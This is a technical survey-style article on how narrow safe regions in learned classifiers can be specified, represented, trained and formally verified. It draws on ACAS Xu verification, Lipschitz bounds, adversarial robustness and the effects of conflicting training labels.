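# Specifying and verifying narrow safe regions in learned decision boundaries

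## What a narrow safe region is

A narrow safe region is a thin part of a model's input space where the model must behave in a specified way, called the *target behaviour*, while it should behave differently on the inputs on either side. For example, a robot might have to follow a person until the person makes a stop gesture. The robot should keep following for almost every camera image it receives. It should stop for only a few, and some of those look very much like images of a person waving. Most of the training examples near these images therefore train the model to keep following, and it may not stop when it must.

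No established literature goes by the name "narrow safe regions", and the relevant work comes from several fields. Learning theory covers which functions a network can represent and how many examples it takes to learn them. Research on adversarial robustness studies small input changes that alter a model's output. Neural network verification proves properties of trained networks, and control engineering provides methods for keeping a physical system within safe limits. Some of the newest cases come from language-model safety. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term, "narrow-boundary safety", but only for the refusals of language models.

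### Classifiers, regions and boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or a list of sensor readings, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes a score for each class, and a fixed rule then picks a class, usually the one with the largest score. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, write this rule as $D(f(x)) = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$, where $f_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$ on input $x$. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. Many networks also pass their scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one without changing their order. In Cohen and Stricman's example, the scores 2, 3 and 5 become 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, so the third class still has the largest score.

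The *decision region* of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that each decision region of such a network is a union of flat-sided pieces called polyhedra. These pieces need not touch, so a region can have several separate parts. Another survey, *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), shows a three-class example in which a few outliers in the training data gave two of the regions odd protuberances, so thin features can appear in learned classifiers where they are not wanted.

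The *decision boundary* is the surface where the output changes from one class to another. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines a point as lying on the boundary between two classes if an arbitrarily small change to the point can switch the prediction between them. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines the boundary as the set of points where the two leading classes have equal scores. For a classifier with a single score $f(x)$, the boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$.

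The distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that gives the input a different class. That smallest change is hard to find exactly, but any change that alters the class gives an upper bound on the distance and is much easier to find. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates the distance this way. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the boundary around test images in many orthogonal directions at once and found a large subspace in which the boundary was only marginally farther away than at its closest point, so the nearest crossing is not an isolated weak spot.

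An *adversarial example* is an input that an adversary has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, though the network would classify the unchanged input correctly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines the opposite property, local robustness. A network is $\delta$-locally robust at a point $x$ if it gives the same class to every $x'$ with $\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta$, that is, to every input in which no coordinate has moved by more than $\delta$. When this property is a requirement, $\delta$ is called the *robustness radius*. In real networks, the largest safe radius varies from point to point. On one network, Katz and colleagues proved that three of five arbitrarily chosen points had no adversarial example within 0.1, while at another point the limit lay between 0.025 and 0.05.

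### A band in the plane

A simple example is a square whose horizontal coordinate $x_1$ and vertical coordinate $x_2$ both run from −1 to 1. A vertical band runs down the middle from the top edge to the bottom and contains every point with $|x_1| \le w/2$. The correct answer is "stop" inside the band and "go" on either side, so the "go" region is in two separate pieces. The band is the narrow safe region, and $w$ is its *width*.

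One score that gets every point right is

$$f(x) = \frac{w}{2} - |x_1|,$$

with "stop" wherever the score is zero or more. It crosses zero at the two edges of the band and climbs no higher than $w/2$ on the centre line.

Now let $w = 0.02$. The band covers 1% of the square, so a classifier that outputs "go" everywhere is 99% accurate on points drawn uniformly at random but wrong on every point in the band. A training set of 100 points drawn the same way has about a 37% chance of containing none from the band.

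Every point in the band lies within 0.01 of a point where "go" is correct, so a correct classifier must change its answer over a very short distance. An input that crosses the edge and changes class is not an adversarial example, because the change of class is correct. If there are "go" examples close to the band's edges, requiring the same answer everywhere within 0.05 of each "go" example would make the classifier wrongly answer "go" across the band.

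A region's width is defined only once a distance measure is specified. If the band is tilted by 45 degrees and its ordinary straight-line width stays at $w$, it is about $0.71w$ across under the measure that Katz and colleagues use, which counts only the largest change in any one coordinate. The choice of scale matters much more than this when inputs mix feet, radians and feet per second.

### Contrary examples outside the band and inside it

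A *contrary example* is a training example that trains the model toward something other than the target behaviour. For the band, that means any "go" example. Its effect depends on which side of the edge it lies. The two cases are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that the data "push against" the safe behaviour.

Suppose a "go" example lies at $x_1 = 0.015$, just outside the band, so it agrees with the specification. Together with a "stop" example at $x_1 = 0.008$, it places the edge between those two points, which neither example could do alone. A network may still fail here, because a smooth function fitted to many "go" examples can output "go" inside the band too. But some function satisfies both the specification and the examples, and better training or more examples near the edge might produce it.

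If the "go" example is moved to $x_1 = 0.004$, it falls inside the band. Its label is then a *conflicting label*, meaning that no model of any size can both reproduce it and meet the specification. More data of the same kind makes the conflict worse. Someone has to decide whether the label is wrong, the band is in the wrong place, or the inputs leave out whatever separates the two cases.

Theorems about safe training often assume that no training label conflicts with the safety requirements. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, under the heading "non-conflicting data". If a training input $x_i$ falls in a safety domain $D_j$ with required label $z_j$, they assume that its own label $y_i$ equals $z_j$. This is reasonable in a proof, but it has to be checked in a real data set.

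Training on only one side of the edge can also cause failures. In a real-robot test reported in *HazardArena* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on safe instructions completed 39.6% of the matched hazardous ones. Adding refusal examples reduced that to 0.4% and barely changed success on the safe instructions.

### Three real cases

The most heavily studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally chose its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too much for comfort on certified avionics hardware, so its developers trained neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues describe the result. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs:

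- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle to the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.0. The chosen advisory is the one with the *lowest* score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away (at least 55,947.691 feet, or about 17 kilometres) and much slower than the aircraft (at most 60 feet per second, against at least 1,145). "Clear of conflict" must then never have the highest score, meaning that it must not be the worst option but need not be the best. The researchers tested the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict" and found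 violations in 35. They later judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The property has stayed in use, and the field's annual contest ran it on all 45 networks in 2023, as described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

Property 2 covers a small box in a corner of the input space. The box fills about one part in 5,000 of the space if the input ranges that Katz and colleagues give for property 7 count as the whole. Because it is in a corner, contrary behaviour can border it on only one side in distance and in each speed, so this well-known property fits the band less closely than the regions where the system advises a turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the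 tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it gives a turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute the gap to the geometry of the turn regions, which are narrower and more intricate, and where small changes in the state switch the advisory.

ACAS Xu also provides a real instance of each kind of contrary example. Property 8 says that with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", an intruder in a certain position behind the aircraft should produce either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. Katz and colleagues found an input on which the network violated this property and disagreed with the table. Boniol and colleagues later showed that the table satisfies the property at every grid state, so the labels were correct and the network had failed to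 learn them. Property 7 forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues had stated it only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and it holds in that table. When Boniol and colleagues extended it to the other four tables, they found violations in the ones for "weak left" and "weak right". If property 7 is meant to hold there, the training data contains conflicting labels, and a network that copied the table perfectly would violate the property. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the property should count as the truth.

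The second case is the robot Lechner and colleagues built, which a person switches on and off with gestures recognised by an image classifier. They found an image of the stop command that the classifier labelled as an activation command after they changed each colour value by at most two levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice.

In the third case, the inputs are text. López-Ávila and colleagues want a language model that refuses to write targeted political manipulation but still answers factual questions about the same election. Their test prompts come in pairs that share a topic and differ only in what the user asks for. There is no obvious way to measure how far apart two such prompts are, and therefore how wide the region is.

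### Specifying, training and verifying

Three separate jobs go into a narrow safe region, and success at one of them does not carry over to the next.

*Specifying* a narrow safe region means writing down which inputs it covers and which outputs are acceptable there. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) defines a property as a pair $(X, Y)$, an input set and an output set, and a network $N$ satisfies it if $N(x) \in Y$ for every $x \in X$. Local robustness is the special case in which $X$ is a small cube around one input and $Y$ requires the class to stay the same. For the band, $X$ is the set of points with $|x_1| \le w/2$ and $Y$ is "stop". A network that outputs "stop" for every input satisfies that property, so a useful specification also has to state where "go" is required. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026)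 notes that a robot that halts partway through a task may drop what it is holding, which the label "stop" alone does not rule out.

*Training* adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its average error on a finite set of examples. This average weights the band only by its share of the examples, and it does not constrain the network's output at points between examples. A developer can add terms to the training objective that push the network towards the specification, but a low final error is still evidence about the examples, not the whole region.

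*Verifying* a property means determining whether it holds for every input it covers. Before the networks were introduced, certification of the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that no number of simulations can prove the absence of faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously. A verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an $x$ in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. The property is false if the verifier finds one and proved if it shows that none exists. It may also run out of time, as happened to Katz and colleagues on four of the 45 networks for property 1.

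A proof covers only the specification as written, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the specification. A counterexample does not show how to change the network. Altering a trained network so that it meets the specification, while changing little else, is a separate task called *repair*. The 35 violations of property 2 show how much depends on the specification. Katz and colleagues decided that the networks could stay as they were, whereas Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use the same property as a running example of unsafe behaviour to remove.

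## How thin a region a network can represent and learn

A network can *represent* a narrow safe region if some setting of its weights gives the required output on every input. Even a very small network can represent an extremely thin band exactly. Whether training finds such a setting also depends on the examples, the objective and the length of training. It often doesn't, and ordinary tests may not reveal the failure.

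### Building the band from ReLU units

The score $w/2 - |x_1|$ for the band in the plane needs only two ReLU units, because $|x_1| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$. The width appears only in the constant $w/2$, so narrowing the band from 0.02 to 0.0002 takes no extra units.

With a peak of only $w/2$, however, this score is very weak inside a thin band. Suppose it has to be $+m$ inside the band and $-m$ outside, with a strip of width $g$ at each edge where it may change. Four units are enough. Writing $R$ for ReLU and $a$ for half the width of the flat top,

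$$f(x) = -m + \frac{2m}{g}\big[R(x_1+a+g) - R(x_1+a) - R(x_1-a) + R(x_1-a-g)\big].$$

The score stays at $-m$ until $x_1 = -a-g$, climbs to $+m$ over a distance $g$, stays there until $x_1 = a$, and falls back to $-m$ over the same distance. The number of units still does not depend on the width, but the weights depend on the gap. The product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must have absolute value $2m/g$, so the squares of all eight weights add up to at least $16m/g$. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) uses this sum of squares to measure a function's complexity, since a network with unlimited units may still have a limit on the total size of its weights. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore penalizes narrow gaps.

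A network with too few units per layer may be unable to represent some shapes. The "go" region is in two pieces, and *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) tested a similar case in the plane. It used leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. With two hidden units, the trained network's boundary was roughly a straight line, while three units produced separate pieces. The two-unit band above avoids this limit only because both of its units depend only on $x_1$, with exactly opposite weights. If the weight vectors of two leaky ReLUs are even slightly out of parallel, the "go" pieces join somewhere, though possibly far outside the square.

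To enclose a region on every side, a network must produce a score with a peak or a trough inside it. Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, show that smooth networks no wider than their input cannot do this at any depth. When they trained such a network to separate a disc from its surroundings, it left a "tunnel" of misclassified points leading out of the disc. Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, usually avoided the tunnel, but it reappeared when training started from weights closer to zero. The initial weights can therefore matter as well as the architecture.

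### The slope a narrow gap requires

The *Lipschitz constant* of a score $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|$ holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose that a target example must score at least $+m$, a contrary example must score at most $-m$, and they are a distance $g$ apart. The score then has to change by at least $2m$ over that distance, so

$$L \ge \frac{2m}{g}.$$

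A point with score $m$ keeps its class under any change smaller than $m/L$, since the score cannot reach zero sooner. The Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees a radius of $m/L$, and the inequality above gives

$$\frac{m}{L} \le \frac{g}{2}.$$

Larger scores do not increase the distance over which a decision is guaranteed not to change. In the earlier example, a "stop" point at 0.008 and a "go" point at 0.015 are 0.007 apart. Scores of $\pm 1$ need a slope of at least 286, which limits the guaranteed distance to 0.0035. Raising the scores to $\pm 10$ raises the minimum slope to 2,857 and leaves that limit unchanged.

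This limit is attainable. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove that if examples of opposite classes are more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies every example correctly and assigns the same class to all points within $c/2$ of it. They add that their function would probably generalise poorly, because it is built around the individual examples.

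*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a limit on the Lipschitz constant $L$ restricts how steep the score is but not the shape of the boundary, so it does not rule out thin regions. Dividing a score with Lipschitz constant $K$ by $K$ brings the constant down to 1 without changing the score's sign, so the boundary stays the same. The score $w/2 - |x_1|$ already has constant 1, and its absolute value at each point is the exact distance to the nearest edge. As a harder test, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on a ring with a nearly fractal snowflake outline, and it reproduced the outline closely.

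The difficulty comes from the training objective. Binary cross-entropy, a standard choice, gives each example a loss of $\log(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)})$, where $y$ is $+1$ for "stop" and $-1$ for "go". The temperature $\tau$ is usually 1. The magnitude of a correct 1-Lipschitz score cannot exceed the distance to the edge, so it is small near a thin band. With $w = 0.02$ and points spread evenly over the square, the best correct 1-Lipschitz score has an average loss of about 0.49. A constant score that outputs "go" everywhere has a loss of 0.056, so minimising the loss removes the band. At $\tau = 100$, the correct score's loss falls to 0.013, while the best constant score's loss stays at 0.056. Béthune and colleagues found the same effect with data in which each class had a large cluster and a small one. At low temperatures, the trained network treated the small clusters as noise.

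Huster and colleagues are objecting to how people calculate $L$ when they write that Lipschitz-based approaches "suffer from some representational limitations", so they only seem to disagree. The exact constant is very hard to compute, so people usually multiply the bounds for the separate layers. For the two-unit network that computes $|x|$, this product is 2 although the true slope is 1. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network computing $|x|$ can have a smaller product when distance is measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Their theorem limits how much the slope can change along a line for a given product. For $n$ parallel bands, each with the flat-topped score above, it implies a product at least $2n$ times the true slope. With ten bands, the guaranteed radius is at most a twentieth of what the true constant would give.

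*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses the term "standard Lipschitz networks" for networks built under such layer-by-layer limits, with activations applied to each unit separately. Béthune and colleagues avoid the problem with an activation that sorts pairs of values, and networks of this kind can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) identifies the ability to approximate all such functions as the relevant test for any constrained family, since no 1-Lipschitz network could match a steeper function.

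Layer-by-layer bounds are still a practical obstacle in large models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), a small language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time. Matching the unconstrained model's 39.5% accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but dividing by $10^{264}$ gives a guarantee too small to be useful.

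Steepness also determines *boundary thickness*. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) measures this along lines from training examples to adversarial versions of them. The thickness is the average length of line on which the difference between the two class probabilities stays between two chosen values, such as 0 and 0.75. For a two-class score with constant slope $s$, those values give a thickness of about $1.95/s$. A band of width 0.02 has only 0.01 between its edge and its centre, so the average slope must be at least 195 for the difference to reach 0.75 at the centre. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, boundaries became thinner when the learning rate dropped late in training. Networks with thicker boundaries coped better with noise and blur, but a narrow region cannot have a thick boundary.

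### What training tends to find

Training puts boundaries where the examples contain features that separate the classes. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) drew 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, with one direction separating the two classes and random noise in the other 99. Their network, with ten hidden layers of 500 units, classified every test point correctly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.50 along the separating direction, 12.36 within the space of the other 99 directions, and 102.0 within a random three-dimensional subspace of that space.

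Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed the fine detail from the CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on the originals had boundaries in the directions that carry this detail, but those boundaries moved far away after a few more training passes over the filtered images. They conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as training includes the features that hold it in place. A narrow region could disappear the same way if later training contains no examples of it.

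For a stripe, the feature a network has to learn is the direction across it. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses almost the same set-up as the band, with one label inside a stripe and the other on both sides. When the weights were free to move far from their starting values, they turned towards the direction across the stripe during training. However, the stripe was about 1.5 wide, so this is weak evidence about a band 0.02 wide.

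A network may not learn the band if an easier feature also predicts the label. A threshold is easier because it needs only one straight piece of boundary, while the band needs two. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a simple feature and a more complex one each predicted the label perfectly, and trained networks used only the simple one, even though the complex boundary would have left more room around the examples. If every "stop" gesture in a robot's training set had the same background, the robot might learn the background instead of the gesture.

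Thin regions also take longer to learn. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes *spectral bias*, the tendency of deep networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function much earlier than the rapidly varying ones. A stripe 0.02 wide needs components that repeat about 50 times per unit of distance, so the network learns its sharp edges late.

Rarity adds a separate delay. *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (Larsson, 2026) analyses a linear model with two yes-or-no features, one present in half of the examples and the other in a small share $q$. Each training step uses one new example. At a learning rate of 1, each step reduces the expected error in the common feature's effect by a quarter and in the rare feature's effect by a fraction $q(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.01, which is the band's share of the square, about 37% of the rare effect is still missing after 100 steps, when the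 common effect is essentially fully learned. The missing part contributes 99 times less to the average error over all inputs than to the average over inputs with the rare feature. Rescaling the rare feature speeds up its learning but also amplifies noise. Larsson proves that rescaling can reduce error on the rare inputs when the rare effect dominates and increase it when the common effect does, even with the best learning rate and stopping time for each.

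Language models show similar delays. They process text in pieces called tokens, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that they learn rare tokens substantially later than frequent ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) considers a task that makes up 0.25% of the training observations. Features for common tasks that reduce the loss more can displace what the model has learned about the rare task, unless the model is wide enough to hold both.

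A limit on the slope does not fix this. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, point out that a predictor can match a Lipschitz function on almost all inputs and still be extremely steep on a small set. Their algorithm produces a predictor that obeys the slope limit everywhere, but it controls the prediction error only on average. Lowering the band's score $w/2 - |x_1|$ to just below zero wherever it is positive removes the band, while the slope stays within 1 and the average error changes by about 0.00005.

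### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a case with a wide gap and plenty of data. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere it was on. A boundary between the spheres could therefore be 0.15 away from each.

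A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. A deliberate search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors in the versions with fewer than 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, which makes errors easy to identify. The boundary is correct if each of 500 coefficients lies between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. Every coefficient was right after training on 50 million points, but 325 were wrong after training on one million. Even with those 325 wrong, 20 million random tests again showed no errors, because the mistakes in different directions nearly cancel at a typical point. When training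 started from a perfect boundary, errors had still appeared after 1,000 steps, and the worst case got worse as training continued, even though the average loss on test points fell.

They also proved a limit for any classifier on these spheres. If it misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10.

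*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* found that boundaries also lie close to correctly classified photographs, which are much more complex than spheres. Across 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the distance to the boundary grew mostly over the first few of the 50 directions searched. The training method affected this distance more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* instead estimates the total size of the boundary, which in the plane is a length. The method samples random points and calculates the estimate from the share that lie within a small distance of the boundary. For the band, points within 0.001 of the boundary make up 0.2% of the square, which corresponds to two edges of length 2. In image tests, a smaller boundary was associated with better accuracy for convolutional networks, but the relationship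 was less stable for fully connected networks. A small boundary is not evidence that a narrow region is present, since the classifier that outputs "go" everywhere has no boundary.

### Random noise and chosen steps

With 10,000 input dimensions, the band contains every point with $|x_1| \le 0.1$, and the test starts from a point on its centre plane. Random noise of length 1 spreads over all 10,000 coordinates, and the squares of its components add up to 1, so a typical component is about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Leaving the band takes a move of more than 0.1 in $x_1$, ten times the typical amount. A step directed along $x_1$ leaves the band once it is longer than 0.1, a tenth of the length of the noise.

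Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for this situation. If a flat boundary is at distance $\epsilon$ and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ in $n$ dimensions, the probability of crossing is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is about $7.5 \times 10^{-23}$ for each edge of the band. If we ran a billion random tests per second for a century, the chance that any of them would fall outside the band would be less than 1 in 2,000.

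Trained networks show the same contrast in a milder form. Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a network on each pair. In the median case, a small, deliberately chosen change altered the class of about 90% of the test images. They also tried 2,000 random changes, up to twice as long, on each of those images. At least one random change altered the class for only 0.17% of the images. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 41%. ResNet50, a standard image network, was tested on the much larger images of ImageNet, and the figure there was only 2.5% at ten times the length.

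Random tests work when the region is thin enough compared with how far the noise moves a point across it, which is much less than the noise's total length. If the half-width were 0.01 instead of 0.1, noise of length 1 would leave the band about a third of the time. Sutton and colleagues likewise find that the contrast disappears when typical distances to the boundary shrink as the dimension grows.

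Average accuracy can miss a thin region for the same reason. Suppose the band runs from $x_1 = 0.1$ to $x_1 = 0.3$, and the test inputs are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin. Fewer than one in $10^{22}$ lands in the band, although nearly all are only about 0.1 away from it, so a classifier that always outputs "go" would pass any test anyone could run this way. Testing can also miss less extreme regions. Even 20 million correct answers, as in the spheres experiment, are compatible at the 95% confidence level with an error rate of 1.5 in 10 million. The classifier could therefore be wrong on all of a narrow region that makes up less than that share of the test distribution.

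## When training examples contradict the target behaviour

When some training examples inside the band have the conflicting label "go", a network that averages the labels around a point keeps the target behaviour only while target examples are in the majority. A network that fits every example makes an error at each conflicting label, however few there are.

### Averaging conflicting labels

Take an input that appears many times in training, with the contrary label in a share $q$ of cases. If a model gives the target behaviour probability $p$ there, its average log loss is

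$$L(p) = -(1-q)\ln p - q\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative is zero at $p = 1-q$, which is the minimum. With 30% contrary labels, the best probability for "stop" is 0.7. A classifier that picks the more probable answer still outputs "stop" every time, and switches to "go" once $q$ passes one half. A system that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, as language models often do, would output "go" 30% of the time. If some examples count for more than others in training, $q$ is the contrary share of the total weight.

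Inputs rarely repeat exactly, so an averaging model has to pool labels from nearby inputs, including contrary labels from outside the region. If it pools everything within 0.05 of the centre line, a band of width 0.02 supplies only 20% of the examples, so the model outputs "go" on the centre line even though every label is correct. If a quarter of the labels in the band conflict as well, only 15% of the pooled examples have the target label.

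Language models also spread their probability over conflicting answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on invented biographies. A thousand of the people had two biographies each, identical except for one fact, such as where the person studied. In one of the models, GPT-2 XL, the prediction became less certain in the last layers as probability shifted to competing answers, whereas a version trained on only one biography per person kept growing more certain. Each model's preferred answer was the second fact for 486 to 503 of the thousand people.

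Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of contrary examples that follow a pattern. Small language models were trained on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, an 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 49% of the two solutions' combined probability. Models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the examples followed it, and in 90% when 80% did.

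Random errors were less damaging. A model of the same size gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could produce, although smaller models showed no such preference on this data. Even with four random errors for each correct solution, the correct one kept 36%, compared with the 20% its frequency alone would predict. When there are several contrary answers, the target only has to be more probable than each one separately. Examples that contradict the target consistently are therefore a greater threat than the same number of scattered mistakes. But consistency alone doesn't determine the outcome, because one false rule of a different design left the correct solution with 56%.

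### Fitting every label

*Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, including mislabelled ones. Large networks can often do this without losing much accuracy on new inputs, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, prove that two-layer networks can fit noisy labels perfectly and still reach the best possible test error when the classes are well separated. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022), however, random labels in CIFAR-10 reduced test accuracy, and making the network wider reduced the damage.

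In the band, an interpolating classifier could output "stop" everywhere except in a tiny spot around each conflicting label. Random tests would almost never land in a spot, but many inputs could be only a short step from one. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, measure this with the *adversarial risk*

$$R_\rho(f) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\text{some } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le\rho \text{ has } f(z)\ne f^*(x)\big].$$

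Here $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs, $f$ is the trained classifier, $f^*$ is the correct one, and $\rho$ is the largest input change allowed. Their theorem uses five more quantities:

- $\mathcal{C}$ is any closed and bounded set of inputs, and $\mu(\mathcal{C})$ is the probability that an input falls in it.
- $N$ is the *covering number*, the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that together cover $\mathcal{C}$.
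- $\eta$ is the label-noise rate, the probability that any given training label is wrong, independently of the others.
- $m$ is the number of training examples, which come independently from $\mu$.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

If there are two classes and

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal{C})\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, *every* classifier that interpolates the training set has $R_\rho(f) \ge \mu(\mathcal{C})/4$. Neither the architecture nor the training method matters.

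The proof considers only the more common class in $\mathcal{C}$, which has at least half of the probability there. It discards any ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of that class. The discarded balls together hold less than half of the class, so the rest cover at least half. Each example of the class has a chance of at least $\eta/(2N)$ of landing in a particular remaining ball with a wrong label, so with enough examples every one of these balls very probably contains a mislabelled example. Two points in the same ball are at most $\rho$ apart, so every input in these balls is then within $\rho$ of a point where an interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer. The factor of 1/4 arises because these balls cover at least half of a class that has at least half of the probability in $\mathcal{C}$.

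The band gives a concrete case. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the band of width 0.02, let $\rho$ be 0.02, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. The balls are then squares with sides of 0.02, and 100 of them cover the band. If all the examples come from the band, so that $\mu(\mathcal{C}) = 1$, then with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the condition is

$$m \ge \frac{8\times100}{0.05}\,\ln\frac{200}{0.01} \approx 158{,}000.$$

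If the examples come from the whole square, the band's share is 0.01 and the requirement rises to 15.8 million examples, of which about 158,000 fall in the band. The requirement is this large mostly because it allows for uneven data. If examples are equally likely to fall anywhere in the band, about 18,400 examples there are enough to put at least one mislabelled example in each of the band's 100 small squares with 99% probability.

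The definition of adversarial risk also counts steps across the band's edge, where the correct answer changes. With $\rho = 0.02$, such a step is possible from every point in the band, so even a perfect classifier would have a high risk here. The proof doesn't depend on these crossings, because it counts only mislabelled examples whose correct class is the same as the input's, and in this case all of them lie inside the band.

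More data of the same quality makes the problem worse, because it puts more wrong labels within reach of each input. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a version of this for models that predict a number. Fitting noisy data loosely does not reduce the best achievable robustness, provided the permitted gap between predictions and labels grows slowly with the sample size. If the gap must stay within a fixed multiple of the noise, the error under input changes of a fixed size eventually grows as data is added. In one simulation with 80 examples, a standard smoothing method had an error of 0.072 and an interpolating one had 0.093. When inputs could shift by 0.05, the errors were 0.158 and 0.827. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise finds that overfitting that looks harmless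 can greatly increase adversarial risk, even when the true model is robust.

### Why networks fail sooner than the theorem predicts

The covering number usually grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need about $10^{784}$ examples to cover it at $\rho = 0.2$. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a training set of 50,000. Far fewer examples are needed if the data is concentrated in a few places. When a share $r$ of the inputs fits inside a single ball, a number of examples on the order of $1/\eta$ guarantees a risk of $r/4$. The number needed falls little for a region that is thin in only one direction, because the region still extends in all the others.

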